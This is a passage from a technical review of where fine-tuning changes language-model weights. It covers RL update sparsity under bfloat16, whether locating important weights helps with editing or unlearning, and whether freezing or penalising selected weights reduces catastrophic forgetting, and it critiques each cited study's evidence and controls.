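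Rounding at each step can't fully explain why weights look unchanged at the end of a run. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds them to bfloat16 only for the model's computations. The master copy accumulates small steps that would be lost to rounding if the weights were stored only in bfloat16. After about 490 steps of 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the same direction, the weight at 0.5 would have moved by 0.002, enough to change its bfloat16 value. If a weight still looks unchanged after a long run with a master copy, its total movement must have been too small relative to its size, perhaps because its steps mostly cancelled out.

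### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes an existing pattern visible, because the master copy preserves small steps. They describe three "gates" that determine which weights appear to change.

The first gate limits how far each RL step changes the model's behaviour. RL trains on the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely, so the new output probabilities stay close to the old ones. If K is the largest permitted difference between them, measured by KL divergence, and h is the curvature along a direction, the weights can move by at most about

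t = √(2K / h)

A direction with a hundredth of the curvature therefore allows a step ten times as long.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that it steers updates towards low-curvature directions and away from the components of each weight matrix with the largest singular values. The formula allows longer steps in flat directions but doesn't by itself imply that training takes them, so this gate needs separate evidence. The third gate is the bfloat16 format, in which a change doesn't show up if it is too small relative to the weight.

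The evidence for the third gate is good. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, as we would expect if rounding had been hiding small weight updates.

The evidence for the second gate is harder to interpret. RL barely changed the leading singular values or their corresponding directions, while SFT changed both much more. But any small update leaves them nearly unchanged, and the comparison does not control for the total size of each method's update.

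Zhu and colleagues also identified "principal weights", the entries that are largest when a matrix is reduced to its leading singular components. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and changed small weights more often. The difference for principal weights was clearer when those that were small in the original matrix were excluded. Rounding would produce the same pattern, because it hides more of the changes to large weights. Measuring the changes in the 32-bit master copy would help to show whether RL changes principal weights less or rounding hides the changes.

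### Overlap between runs

The claim of a stable footprint is based on five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and methods. For each pair of runs, Zhu and colleagues divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the query matrix of the thirteenth block, this overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The other matrices in the block gave similar results.

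The chance figure assumes that every weight in the matrix is equally likely to change, which is wrong if rounding hides more changes to large weights. Suppose half the weights are small and each has a 90% chance of showing a change, while the other half are large and each has a 30% chance. Each run then changes 60% of the weights. If two runs are otherwise independent, both change 45% of the weights and at least one changes 75%, so the overlap is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. If every weight had the same 60% chance of changing, the overlap would be only 0.43. Weight size alone could therefore produce an overlap as large as the one observed.

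These probabilities are invented, but random movement could plausibly produce a difference like this. Over 1,000 steps of 10⁻⁶ in random directions, a weight typically drifts by about 3 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly half the spacing between representable values near 0.01, but far too little to change a stored weight of 0.5. Comparing weights of similar size would give a fairer baseline. The same problem affects the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues reported.

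Zhu and colleagues found that the changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the attention output matrix. The stripes kept their positions as training went on. Typical weight size can differ from row to row and from column to column, so it could still explain the stripes.

To test whether the pretrained geometry causes the footprint, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the model computes. They rotated the value matrix and cancelled the effect with a matching rotation of the output matrix. In one of the layers, they also shuffled the attention heads. After RL, the changed positions in these two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only about as much as expected by chance. The overlap stayed high in the layers they had not rewritten.

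Shuffling the heads provides weak evidence because it also moves their weights to new positions. Unless the heads are put back in order before the comparison, the overlap should drop sharply whatever caused the footprint. The rotation is more informative because it mixes the weights within each head. It shows that the footprint depends on the particular numbers in the matrices, but it can't show that curvature is responsible, because rotation also changes which weights are large and therefore where rounding would reveal changes.

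The rotated model had exactly the same abilities as the original when training began, yet RL visibly changed different weights. We therefore can't locate an ability by looking at which weights changed. Rotations also weaken claims based on removing single weights.

### Same positions, different directions

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict the idea of a shared footprint. In June 2026, they reported that separate RL runs from the same model make nearly orthogonal updates, meaning that the updates point in unrelated directions. They measured this layer by layer with cosine similarity:

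cos(δ_A, δ_B) = (δ_A · δ_B) / (‖δ_A‖ ‖δ_B‖)

Here δ_A and δ_B are the changes made by the two runs. The measure is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Two fine-tuning runs can have complete overlap in the positions of the weights they change, yet the cosine similarity between their changes can be zero. This happens, for example, if one run changes four weights by (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other changes the same weights by (1, −1, 1, −1).

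One of the pairs that Wu and colleagues tested consisted of two 7-billion-weight mathematics models trained from Qwen2.5-Math. Training changed 14.3% of the weights in one model and 23.3% in the other. If the positions of these changes were independent, about 3.3% of the weights would have changed in both models, but 11.5% did. Nearly half of the weights that changed in both models moved in opposite directions, about as often as expected by chance.

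The older tolerance of 10⁻⁵ affects these figures, and weight size may explain much of the overlap, as it could in Zhu and colleagues' runs. A cosine similarity near zero also does not prove that the runs learned different things. If each update contained a small useful part common to both runs and a much larger amount of random drift, the drift would keep the similarity near zero.

Wu and colleagues base their claim of divergence partly on the results of merging models. Averaging the weights of the two 7-billion-weight RL models produced a model that scored 63.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This was lower than the scores of the two RL models (72.5% and 80.1%) and of the model both were trained from (71.5%). Averaging two SFT models from the same starting point gave 71.9%, slightly above the better of the two. The useful changes in the RL models evidently did not combine well.

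Opposing changes can't be the only reason that averaging models lowers their scores. In a pair of smaller models, one trained on mathematics and the other on code, only about a tenth of the shared positions moved in opposite directions. Averaging the two models still cut the score on HumanEval, a programming test, to 15.2%, from the parents' 32.9% and 36.6%. Some of these losses may also come from answer formats. The code model scored 57% on MATH but only 5% on the much easier GSM8K, which suggests that the scoring missed many correct answers.

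### What a changed weight reveals

A weight's stored value changes only if training moves the weight far enough relative to its size. Random drift can do this to a small weight, so a changed value doesn't show that the new skill needs the change. An unchanged value is even weaker evidence about what the skill needs, because the weight may have moved by less than the format can record or may already have had a good value.

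A more direct test would be to reset a chosen set of weights to their earlier values. If this removed the new skill but left older abilities intact, the skill would depend on those changes. As a control, researchers could reset the same number of other changed weights of similar size. Skill grafting, conversely, tests whether the changes are enough to transfer the skill to the original model. Both tests would locate only what fine-tuning added, because most of what a model uses to solve a mathematics problem, including its ability to understand the problem's language, was already present beforehand. Methods that choose which weights to freeze by how much they changed therefore need evidence from measurements of forgetting.

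## Whether an important weight is the right one to change

Unlike a record of what fine-tuning changed, removing a weight can show whether an ability depends on it. Many methods for editing and fine-tuning models locate the weights that an ability depends on and change only those, on the assumption that if damaging certain weights destroys an ability, changing those weights is the best way to alter or improve it. This assumption can fail even in a model with four weights.

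### A bottleneck

Suppose a model answers two questions with numbers:

answer 1 = c × a₁

answer 2 = c × a₂ + b

With c = 1, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 3 and b = 0, the model outputs 2 and 3, but the correct outputs are 2 and 4. The last column of the table shows the smallest squared error the model can reach if training changes only one weight.

| Weight | Answers with the weight set to zero | Best answers from changing it alone |
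|---|---|---|
| c | 0 and 0 | 2.46 and 3.69 |
| a₂ | 2 and 0 | 2 and 4 |
| b | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |

Both answers depend on c, but c is the worst of the three weights to change, because changing it to raise the second answer also raises the first. Changing b fixes the mistake completely, but a removal test would find c and miss b, because b is already zero and neither answer depends on it.

An important weight can also be harder to train because it multiplies large numbers. If a₁ and a₂ were 200 and 300 and c were 0.01, the answers would still be 2 and 3. But adding 0.001 to c would now change them by 0.2 and 0.3, while adding 0.001 to b would change the second answer by only 0.001. A step size that suits b could ruin both answers if used for c.

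### Tracing and editing facts

Doubts that an important weight is the right one to change in a language model go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which compared where a model seems to store a fact with where researchers can change it.

To find where a model holds a fact, they used causal tracing. The model first reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. It then reads the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. Finally, the researchers copy some of the feed-forward outputs from the clean run into the noisy one and see how much of the probability returns:

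tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy subject, restored outputs) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

A large effect means the restored outputs carry much of the information needed for the answer. Hase and colleagues usually restored five adjacent layers at a time.

They changed facts with ROME, which adds a rank-one update to one down-projection so that the subject triggers a new answer. They tested it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model already output correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts.

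Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits at a layer generally worked no better for facts with larger tracing effects there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing could add little to these figures, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Paraphrased prompts provide a better test. Layer choice explained only 28% of the variation in success on these prompts, but adding tracing still explained only another 2.4 percentage points.

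Hase and colleagues also tried removal instead of tracing. They set feed-forward outputs to zero and measured how much of the correct answer's probability was lost. This did not predict editing success either. Tracing also did little to predict success at erasing facts. It explained at most 0.5 percentage points of additional variation on every measure except the neighbourhood score, which checks for side effects on similar subjects.

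Tracing helped most in "fact forcing", a task that closely resembles tracing. The edit had to make the model give the right answer even when the subject was noisy. When the researchers fine-tuned five layers for this task, including the tracing effect raised the explained variation from 63.4% to 66.6%. This increase was statistically significant, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others, much as b can correct an answer that normally depends on c and a₂. Tracing could be right about where the information is, but their results show that this is a poor guide to which layer to edit for a particular fact. Averaged tracing results still helped in developing ROME, because they pointed to the last token of the subject as a good place to apply the edit.

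### What a successful edit proves

Researchers also use the assumption in reverse, treating a successful edit as evidence that they have found where the model holds an ability. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads.

They began with an existing method that selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This worked much better than the same procedure on random sets of 16 heads, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special. But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so a head that distinguishes true from false poorly will also get a poor vector, even if a better vector would have worked there.

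Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit at each location instead of using a fixed vector. For a single head h, the edit changes the residual stream r as follows:

r_new = r + (a · o) W_h b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h. Training adjusts b, which determines what the edit adds, and a, which determines how strongly the edit adds it for each token. The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

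When Wang and Veitch trained the edits, random sets of heads often did as well as the selected 16, and both did nearly as well as training the output matrices for all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

They conclude that a successful edit shows only that researchers can change the behaviour from that location. To show that the model's truthfulness is located there, researchers would at least have to show that the location is necessary for it.

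However, the single-head edits are less local than they sound. Only b is specific to the chosen head, while a can draw on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so a random head may succeed partly because the edit uses information from the other heads. The original 16 heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some special connection with what the model treats as true. And because the method chose them by what their activations predict, the experiment can't show whether heads chosen by the effect of removing them would be better places to edit.

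### Training only the largest weights

If importance is a good guide to which weights to train, super weights should be ideal, since setting them to zero can ruin a model. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training only a chosen set of weights in OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions. They compared the largest weights, most of them in down-projections, with random weights from the down-projections and with a LoRA update to the same matrices.

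| Weights trained | Number of trained values | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Largest 100 | 100 | 25.3% |
| Largest 4,096 | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Largest 8,192 | 8,192 | about 25% |
| Largest 4,096 and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

Training the largest weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and the same happened in OLMo-7B. In the smaller model, the results for random weights and LoRA come from one run each. Chance is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between training random weights and training the largest ones, but it is less clear how much the successful methods improved the model. LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.9% in one experiment and averaged 62.9% over ten runs in another. The corresponding figures for OLMo-7B were 77.3% and 66.1%, the second of which is below the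 untrained model's 73.3%.

Most of the trained weights were probably not super weights. Subramanian and colleagues say in describing their method that they chose weights by size, but in discussing its limitations they say that they used activation spikes. Spikes could not have identified thousands of weights, since a search over 1,000 passages found only 58 positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest spikes. Large weights are not necessarily critical, and the researchers tested the effect of removing only two weights in each OLMo model.

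The experiment therefore shows that training the largest weights failed, but not that training critical weights fails. A handful of critical weights in the set might have caused all the damage. To settle this, one could train the largest 4,096 weights with the known super weights frozen, and then train only the super weights.

A weight's size alone may also be a poor way to decide whether to train it. *GD-FPS* (2025) argues that size reflects what the model learned in pretraining and ignores the new task, so its method multiplies each weight's size by the size of the weight's inputs on the new data. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) suggests that large weights adapt less readily because they encode important features from pretraining.

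### Could the learning rate explain the failure?

Subramanian and colleagues argue that a few thousand separate weights cover only a tiny fraction of the directions useful for fine-tuning, which they estimate at about six millionths for 8,192 weights. This might explain why LoRA does better, but they acknowledge that it can't explain the collapse, because it applies equally to random weights. They also argue that changing isolated weights disrupts their relationship with the rest of the layer. But random weights are just as isolated, so isolation alone doesn't explain why large weights are different.

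Their proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large output, then a large gradient and a large update. This is doubtful, because they trained with AdamW, which largely evens out update sizes.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that optimisers protect super weights. If a weight's input is M times larger than usual, its gradient is M times larger and its curvature M² times larger. A method that divides the gradient by the curvature would move the weight by only 1/M as much. But AdamW does not divide by curvature, as they note, and the trained weights moved by 8% on average and by as much as 31%. Their measurements in a small Qwen model don't support the theory well either. They expected curvature to be about 100 times higher at large weights than at random ones, but the median ratio was 0.86.

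A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too high. When a training step moves a down-projection weight, the output changes by the size of the step times the neuron's activation. If the activation is 100 times larger than usual, the same step has 100 times the effect, as with c in the bottleneck example. Subramanian and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in every experiment, which could suit random weights but be far too high for super weights.

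When they trained the 4,096 largest weights and their neighbours, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, which looks like a clear case of excessively large steps. In the runs without neighbours, the training loss fell while perplexity on validation data rose sharply. That is less typical of overly large steps, although large changes could improve the fit to the training questions while damaging the rest of the model. Repeating the experiment at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ would be an easy way to check whether the steps were too large. The best rate can depend on what is being trained. Wang and Veitch, for example, used a rate 20 times higher for a single head than for all the heads together.

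### Importance can move during training

Even if researchers correctly identify the components that a model uses for a task, training may change which ones it uses. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at each stage of fine-tuning. A circuit is a small network of components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. The circuits changed considerably, especially in the attention matrices, even for tasks that the model already did well.

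They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on arithmetic, updating either the 800 components in its original circuit or 800 random ones. Updating either set worked better than updating the whole model, but the circuit's components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Updating fewer components seems to have helped more than choosing the right ones.

Choosing components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned copy worked much better. This suggests that locating components can be useful if it reflects how the model will work after training, but this method requires fine-tuning the model twice.

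Chen and colleagues think that location is a better guide for factual knowledge, because the feed-forward parts of a circuit change less. When they tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, updating located components reduced accuracy to 26.4%, and updating random components reduced it to 28.4%. This is slight evidence, because both results are close to the 25% expected from guessing and the test could show only a small difference.

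### Location and lasting removal

The best evidence that location matters comes from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget chosen information. That evidence is mixed if success means only that the model stops giving the information. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing random regions worked equally well. By contrast, *CLUE* (2025) reports that methods that first locate the weights to change preserve other abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning. These findings can all be right, because changing fewer weights may limit side effects wherever those weights are.

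A model can also stop giving information without losing it. In the bottleneck example, setting b to −3 makes the second answer zero, but c and a₂ still produce the original 3. Any later training that moves b back towards zero will restore the answer.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether targeting the right weights prevents this. They trained the personal details of invented people into known sets of weights in two OLMo models. They then measured whether unlearning changed those weights more than others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, a leading method, suppressed email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model almost as well as an oracle method that could change only the correct weights. But SimNPO scored just 0.515 for targeting those weights, compared with 0.915 for the oracle.

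The difference appeared after further training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people, then prompted them up to 200 times for each person whose information was supposed to have been removed. The oracle method leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and two methods that search for where the information is stored leaked many. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the oracle was no more resistant than SimNPO.

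The oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. Applying the oracle's objective to the same number of random weights would be a better control. Information in ordinary models may also be less neatly confined than in these models.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) studied two models without this artificial separation and located weight vectors that encode particular concepts. It found that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly disabling the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Researchers can thus change a model's output by editing many different weights, but removing the knowledge may require editing the weights that encode it.

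## Freezing some weights to prevent forgetting

Training a model on new text can damage what it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues saw a severe case when they trained Llama 2 7B, without its lowest-scoring 1% of weights, on 200,000 Chinese texts. Its perplexity on English rose from 14 to 488. If important weights are often poor ones to train, freezing them might prevent such losses. But changes to the other weights could do just as much damage, so the idea needs to be tested separately.

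### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known early version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. While the network learns a new task, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ F(θ − θ₀)²

Here θ₀ is a weight's value before the new training, F is its diagonal Fisher information on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because F approximates the curvature of the old task's loss, the penalty estimates how much that loss will rise.

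Suppose two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both start at 1, with F = 1 for θ₁ and F = 0.01 for θ₂. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 3.

| Training | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ | Estimated rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.126 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| θ₁ frozen | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |

Here the penalty and the freeze work equally well, because the new task can be learned by changing θ₂ instead of θ₁. If the new task instead needed θ₁ to be 2, with a loss of ½(θ₁ − 2)², freezing θ₁ would prevent any learning, while EWC would move it to 1.5 and do some damage to the old task. Freezing θ₁ also doesn't limit changes to the other weights. Moving θ₂ by 10 would raise the old loss by 0.5, even though θ₂ looked unimportant at the start. A frozen weight may also stop working for the old task if changes in earlier layers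 alter its inputs.

Freezing any weights limits how far a model can change, so freezing well-chosen weights should reduce forgetting more than freezing the same number at random. Lowering the learning rate and mixing old data into the new (replay) also reduce forgetting. A method offers no advantage if the model forgets less only because it learns less, so a fair comparison needs equal performance on the new task.

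### Freezing the core linguistic region

Zhang and colleagues froze the core linguistic region that they had located by scoring weights on six languages. They trained Llama 2 7B on 100,000 Arabic sentences, either with all weights trainable or with the top 5% frozen. The table gives the perplexities at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Training | Arabic | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 3.57 | 20.6 | 563 |
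| Top 5% frozen | 3.56 | 18.8 | 90.8 |

Freezing the region did not impair the model's learning of Arabic, but it only partly protected the other languages. In the researchers' other experiments, the model started with a perplexity of about 14 on English and between 6.5 and 8.7 on Chinese. If those figures apply here, the freeze prevented about a quarter of the rise in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on English and two fifths of the rise on Chinese.

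Freezing the weights made almost no difference when the learning rate was ten times lower. The lower rate reduced forgetting by itself, but it also slowed the learning of Arabic. Determining which remedy is better would require training at the lower rate until Arabic perplexity reached 3.56, then comparing forgetting in the other languages. The main experiment also included no runs with a random 5% of weights frozen or with English and Chinese text mixed in.

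The region contains the dimensions with massive activations. Large weight updates may be especially harmful there, as they may be for super weights. Freezing the region might therefore help only at the higher learning rate because it prevents instability, not because it protects stored knowledge of grammar. Freezing only the weights connected to those dimensions would test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues consider a hard freeze unsuitable for large datasets, and suggest limiting the size of the updates to the region instead.

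### Scoring weights on general text

Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, used a penalty of this kind with LoRA. They first trained the model on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and recorded how much each weight's movement reduced the loss. They then gave each weight the score

Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

where ω is the reduction in loss credited to the weight, Δ is the total distance it moved, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight moves a distance Δ to the bottom of a bowl with curvature h, it reduces the loss by ½hΔ², so Ω is about ½h. The score therefore estimates much the same quantity as the Fisher term in EWC. Computing it took just over an hour, compared with about 26 hours for the Fisher information.

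During training on the new task, the penalty is ΣΩ(θ − θ₀)², and its multiplier is larger for layers with higher overall scores. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on SciQ (science questions) and MedMCQA (medical questions). Perplexity is measured on general text after training on the task.

| Training | Perplexity after SciQ | SciQ accuracy | Perplexity after MedMCQA | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
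| None | 4.94 | 95.1% | 4.94 | 18.5% |
| LoRA on the task | 5.05 | 96.2% | 5.04 | 53.7% |
| LoRA on general text, then the task | 5.31 | 96.1% | 5.15 | 53.1% |
| EWC with LoRA | 4.88 | 96.3% | 4.79 | 56.4% |
| Layer and weight penalties | 4.64 | 97.1% | 4.64 | 55.8% |

The penalised model learned the new tasks about as well as the others. But ordinary LoRA had caused little forgetting, so the penalty had little to prevent. The penalised model ended with a lower perplexity than the original, presumably because it had just trained on the Pile, which was also used to test general ability. The penalty may therefore have preserved what the model had just learned from the Pile as well as its older abilities. Most of the penalty's effect came from the scores for individual weights, since removing the layer multipliers raised perplexity after SciQ only from 4.64 to 4.75.

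On a third task, PiQA, each question has two possible answers, and every method scored between 47% and 51% with this model. That is about chance, so the results can't show whether the penalty interferes with learning. Song and colleagues did not try a lower learning rate, replay, or an equally strong penalty that ignored the importance scores.

*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* (Wan and Zhao, 2026) freezes every weight whose average absolute gradient on general text exceeds a threshold. On the same three tasks, its reported accuracies for Llama 3.2 3B are within 0.1 points of the penalty's. These results are weak evidence because most of the baseline scores and the computing times are identical to those of Song and colleagues, and the discussion describes a penalty that rises and falls during training, although the method has no penalty.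 Wan and Zhao also do not state what share of the weights they froze.

### LoKI

In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues freeze nearly all weights and train only those that score as unimportant, rather than freezing a small important set. They group the weights in each down-projection by the dimension of the residual stream they feed. To score a group, they scale its output from zero to its normal value in seven steps and average the gradient across the steps, using MMLU questions. They then train the lowest-scoring groups, choosing the same number in every layer.

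Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to call software functions, and forgetting was measured as the average relative drop in score on six general benchmarks. DoRA and PiSSA are variants of LoRA.

| Method | Function-calling accuracy | Average drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of groups | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of groups | 58.9% | 1.2% |

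With 30% of the groups, LoKI learned the new task as well as the best alternative and forgot much less. Models trained with the other methods may have scored lower partly because they stopped answering in the expected format. After LoRA training, accuracy was 43% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%.

The importance scores may matter less than spreading the trained groups evenly across layers. In a small Qwen model trained to rank search results, training the lowest-scoring 10% of groups in the whole network caused an average drop of 30.5%, not far below the 39.0% from training the highest-scoring 10%. Training the lowest-scoring 10% within each layer reduced the drop to 8.9%. The comparison lacks a random 10% within each layer, and if training those groups caused an equally small drop, the scores would be unnecessary.

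When Wang and colleagues trained 30% of the groups in the Qwen model instead of 10%, they also multiplied the learning rate by 0.4, and the average drop shrank to 0.5%. They attribute this improvement to the lower learning rate. The experiments did not include replay.

### Core weights for each task

Forgetting also occurs when developers fine-tune a model on several tasks in turn. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (Wang, Liang and Peng, 2025) describes a method called CPI-FT, which first fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each task for a short time. The 1% of weights that change most in each copy become that task's core region. Two tasks join the same group if their core regions share at least a tenth of the weights in the two regions combined. CPI-FT then copies each task's core weights into a single model, blends the remaining weights, and trains the model on one group at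 a time, freezing the core regions of earlier groups.

*DPI* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grouping and freezing as CPI-FT but omits the copying and blending. The results are almost the same. Llama 2 7B scored 53.5% on GSM8K with CPI-FT and 53.4% with DPI, compared with 48.2% after ordinary training on all the tasks together. The two papers share an author and report identical baseline scores, so DPI is not an independent replication.

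The clearest test of forgetting is in the CPI-FT paper, where the method is called DPI. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and then on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They then repeated the experiment in reverse order. The figures are changes in score on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Mathematics lost during Alpaca training | Alpaca gained | Alpaca lost during mathematics training | Mathematics gained |
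|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Multi-stage fine-tuning | 16.2 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Core weights frozen | 5.7 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Freezing some weights prevented more than two thirds of the forgetting, but the model learned the second task slightly less well than under full fine-tuning. How the two baselines differ is unclear, since both train on one task and then the other.

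Such a large effect from freezing 1% of the weights is surprising, because Adam-type optimisers spread their changes widely and, as skill grafting showed, the size of a weight's change is only a rough guide to whether it matters. Freezing a random 1% would therefore be an especially useful control. The "random" baseline in both papers uses random groupings of tasks, not random weights. Neither paper includes a test with a lower learning rate. CPI-FT's last phase trains again on samples of data from each group, so some of its advantage in the multi-task comparison may come from replay.

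### New facts and old facts

The methods described so far assume that protecting the right weights will preserve old abilities. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of new information the model learned mattered more for preserving facts than the choice of weights. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

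| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Up- and gate-projections | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Down-projections | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Attention query matrices | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

In general, the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. Training every weight did little harm if the data contained no new facts, so changing important weights is not enough to cause this kind of forgetting. The query matrices were an exception to the general pattern. Training them taught the model fewer new facts than training the down-projections, but also preserved fewer old ones, possibly because it taught the question format less well. The model with trained query matrices answered only 91% of the familiar training questions correctly,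 compared with 96% for the model with trained down-projections.

Freezing the feed-forward weights is therefore useful for teaching a format or style, but not for teaching facts. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the same model on Alpaca instructions. Its factual accuracy fell 0.9 points from its peak when they trained only the attention weights, compared with 7.4 points when they trained all the weights. With attention-only training, the model's answers beat reference answers in 47% of comparisons, against 51% after full fine-tuning and 39% before training. The comparisons used only 200 instructions, so the gap between 47% and 51% could be due to chance.

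Forgetting also depends on how closely the new names resemble real ones, not only on the number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model learned all of them. A million realistic names reduced its recall of real places by 39 points, while a million identifiers reduced it by about 4. With 10,000 places, realistic names caused 10.3 points of forgetting. Replacing parts of those names with random tokens reduced this first to 7.2 points and then to 3.8, and pure identifiers caused 2.1.

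They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a matrix links a vector k for each subject to an answer. Learning a new fact changes the scores for an old subject by

(push towards the new answer) × (k_new · k_old)

If the vectors for Bergadena and Milan have length 1 and a dot product of 0.7, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Milan's score for "Greece", by 70% as much as Bergadena's. Enough of these updates can make the model place Milan in Greece. This interference occurs in whichever weights store the new fact, so freezing some weights may not prevent it if the model learns the fact in others instead.

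Kaplan and colleagues also compared several ways of limiting it, choosing the best setting for each.

| Method | New facts learned | Old facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

EWC did only slightly better than a penalty applied equally to all weights. Making the EWC penalty much stronger raised recall of old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. This was not an ideal test of EWC, because the researchers lacked the pretraining data and had to estimate the Fisher information from the familiar questions in the training set.

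Self-distillation penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a copy saved early in training, rather than protecting particular weights. The penalty worked equally well when applied only to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probabilities at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. Self-distillation may work because it directly discourages shifts in probability from one plausible answer, such as Italy, to another, such as Greece.

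### Rare tokens in the output matrix

Learning a new language or subject can also cause forgetting in the output embeddings, the rows of the final matrix that score each possible next token. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied this by training several models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measuring the rise in loss on English and code.

They froze one group of weights at a time. The groups were equal in size, and each contained the weights with the smallest typical gradients in one part of the model. The table gives the share of forgetting that each freeze prevented.

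| Model | Weights frozen | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 38.7 million | 31% | 3% | 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80.6 million | 34% | −1% | 0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.2 million | 37% | 0% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 176.6 million | 31% | −1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 110 million | 51% | shared | 12% |

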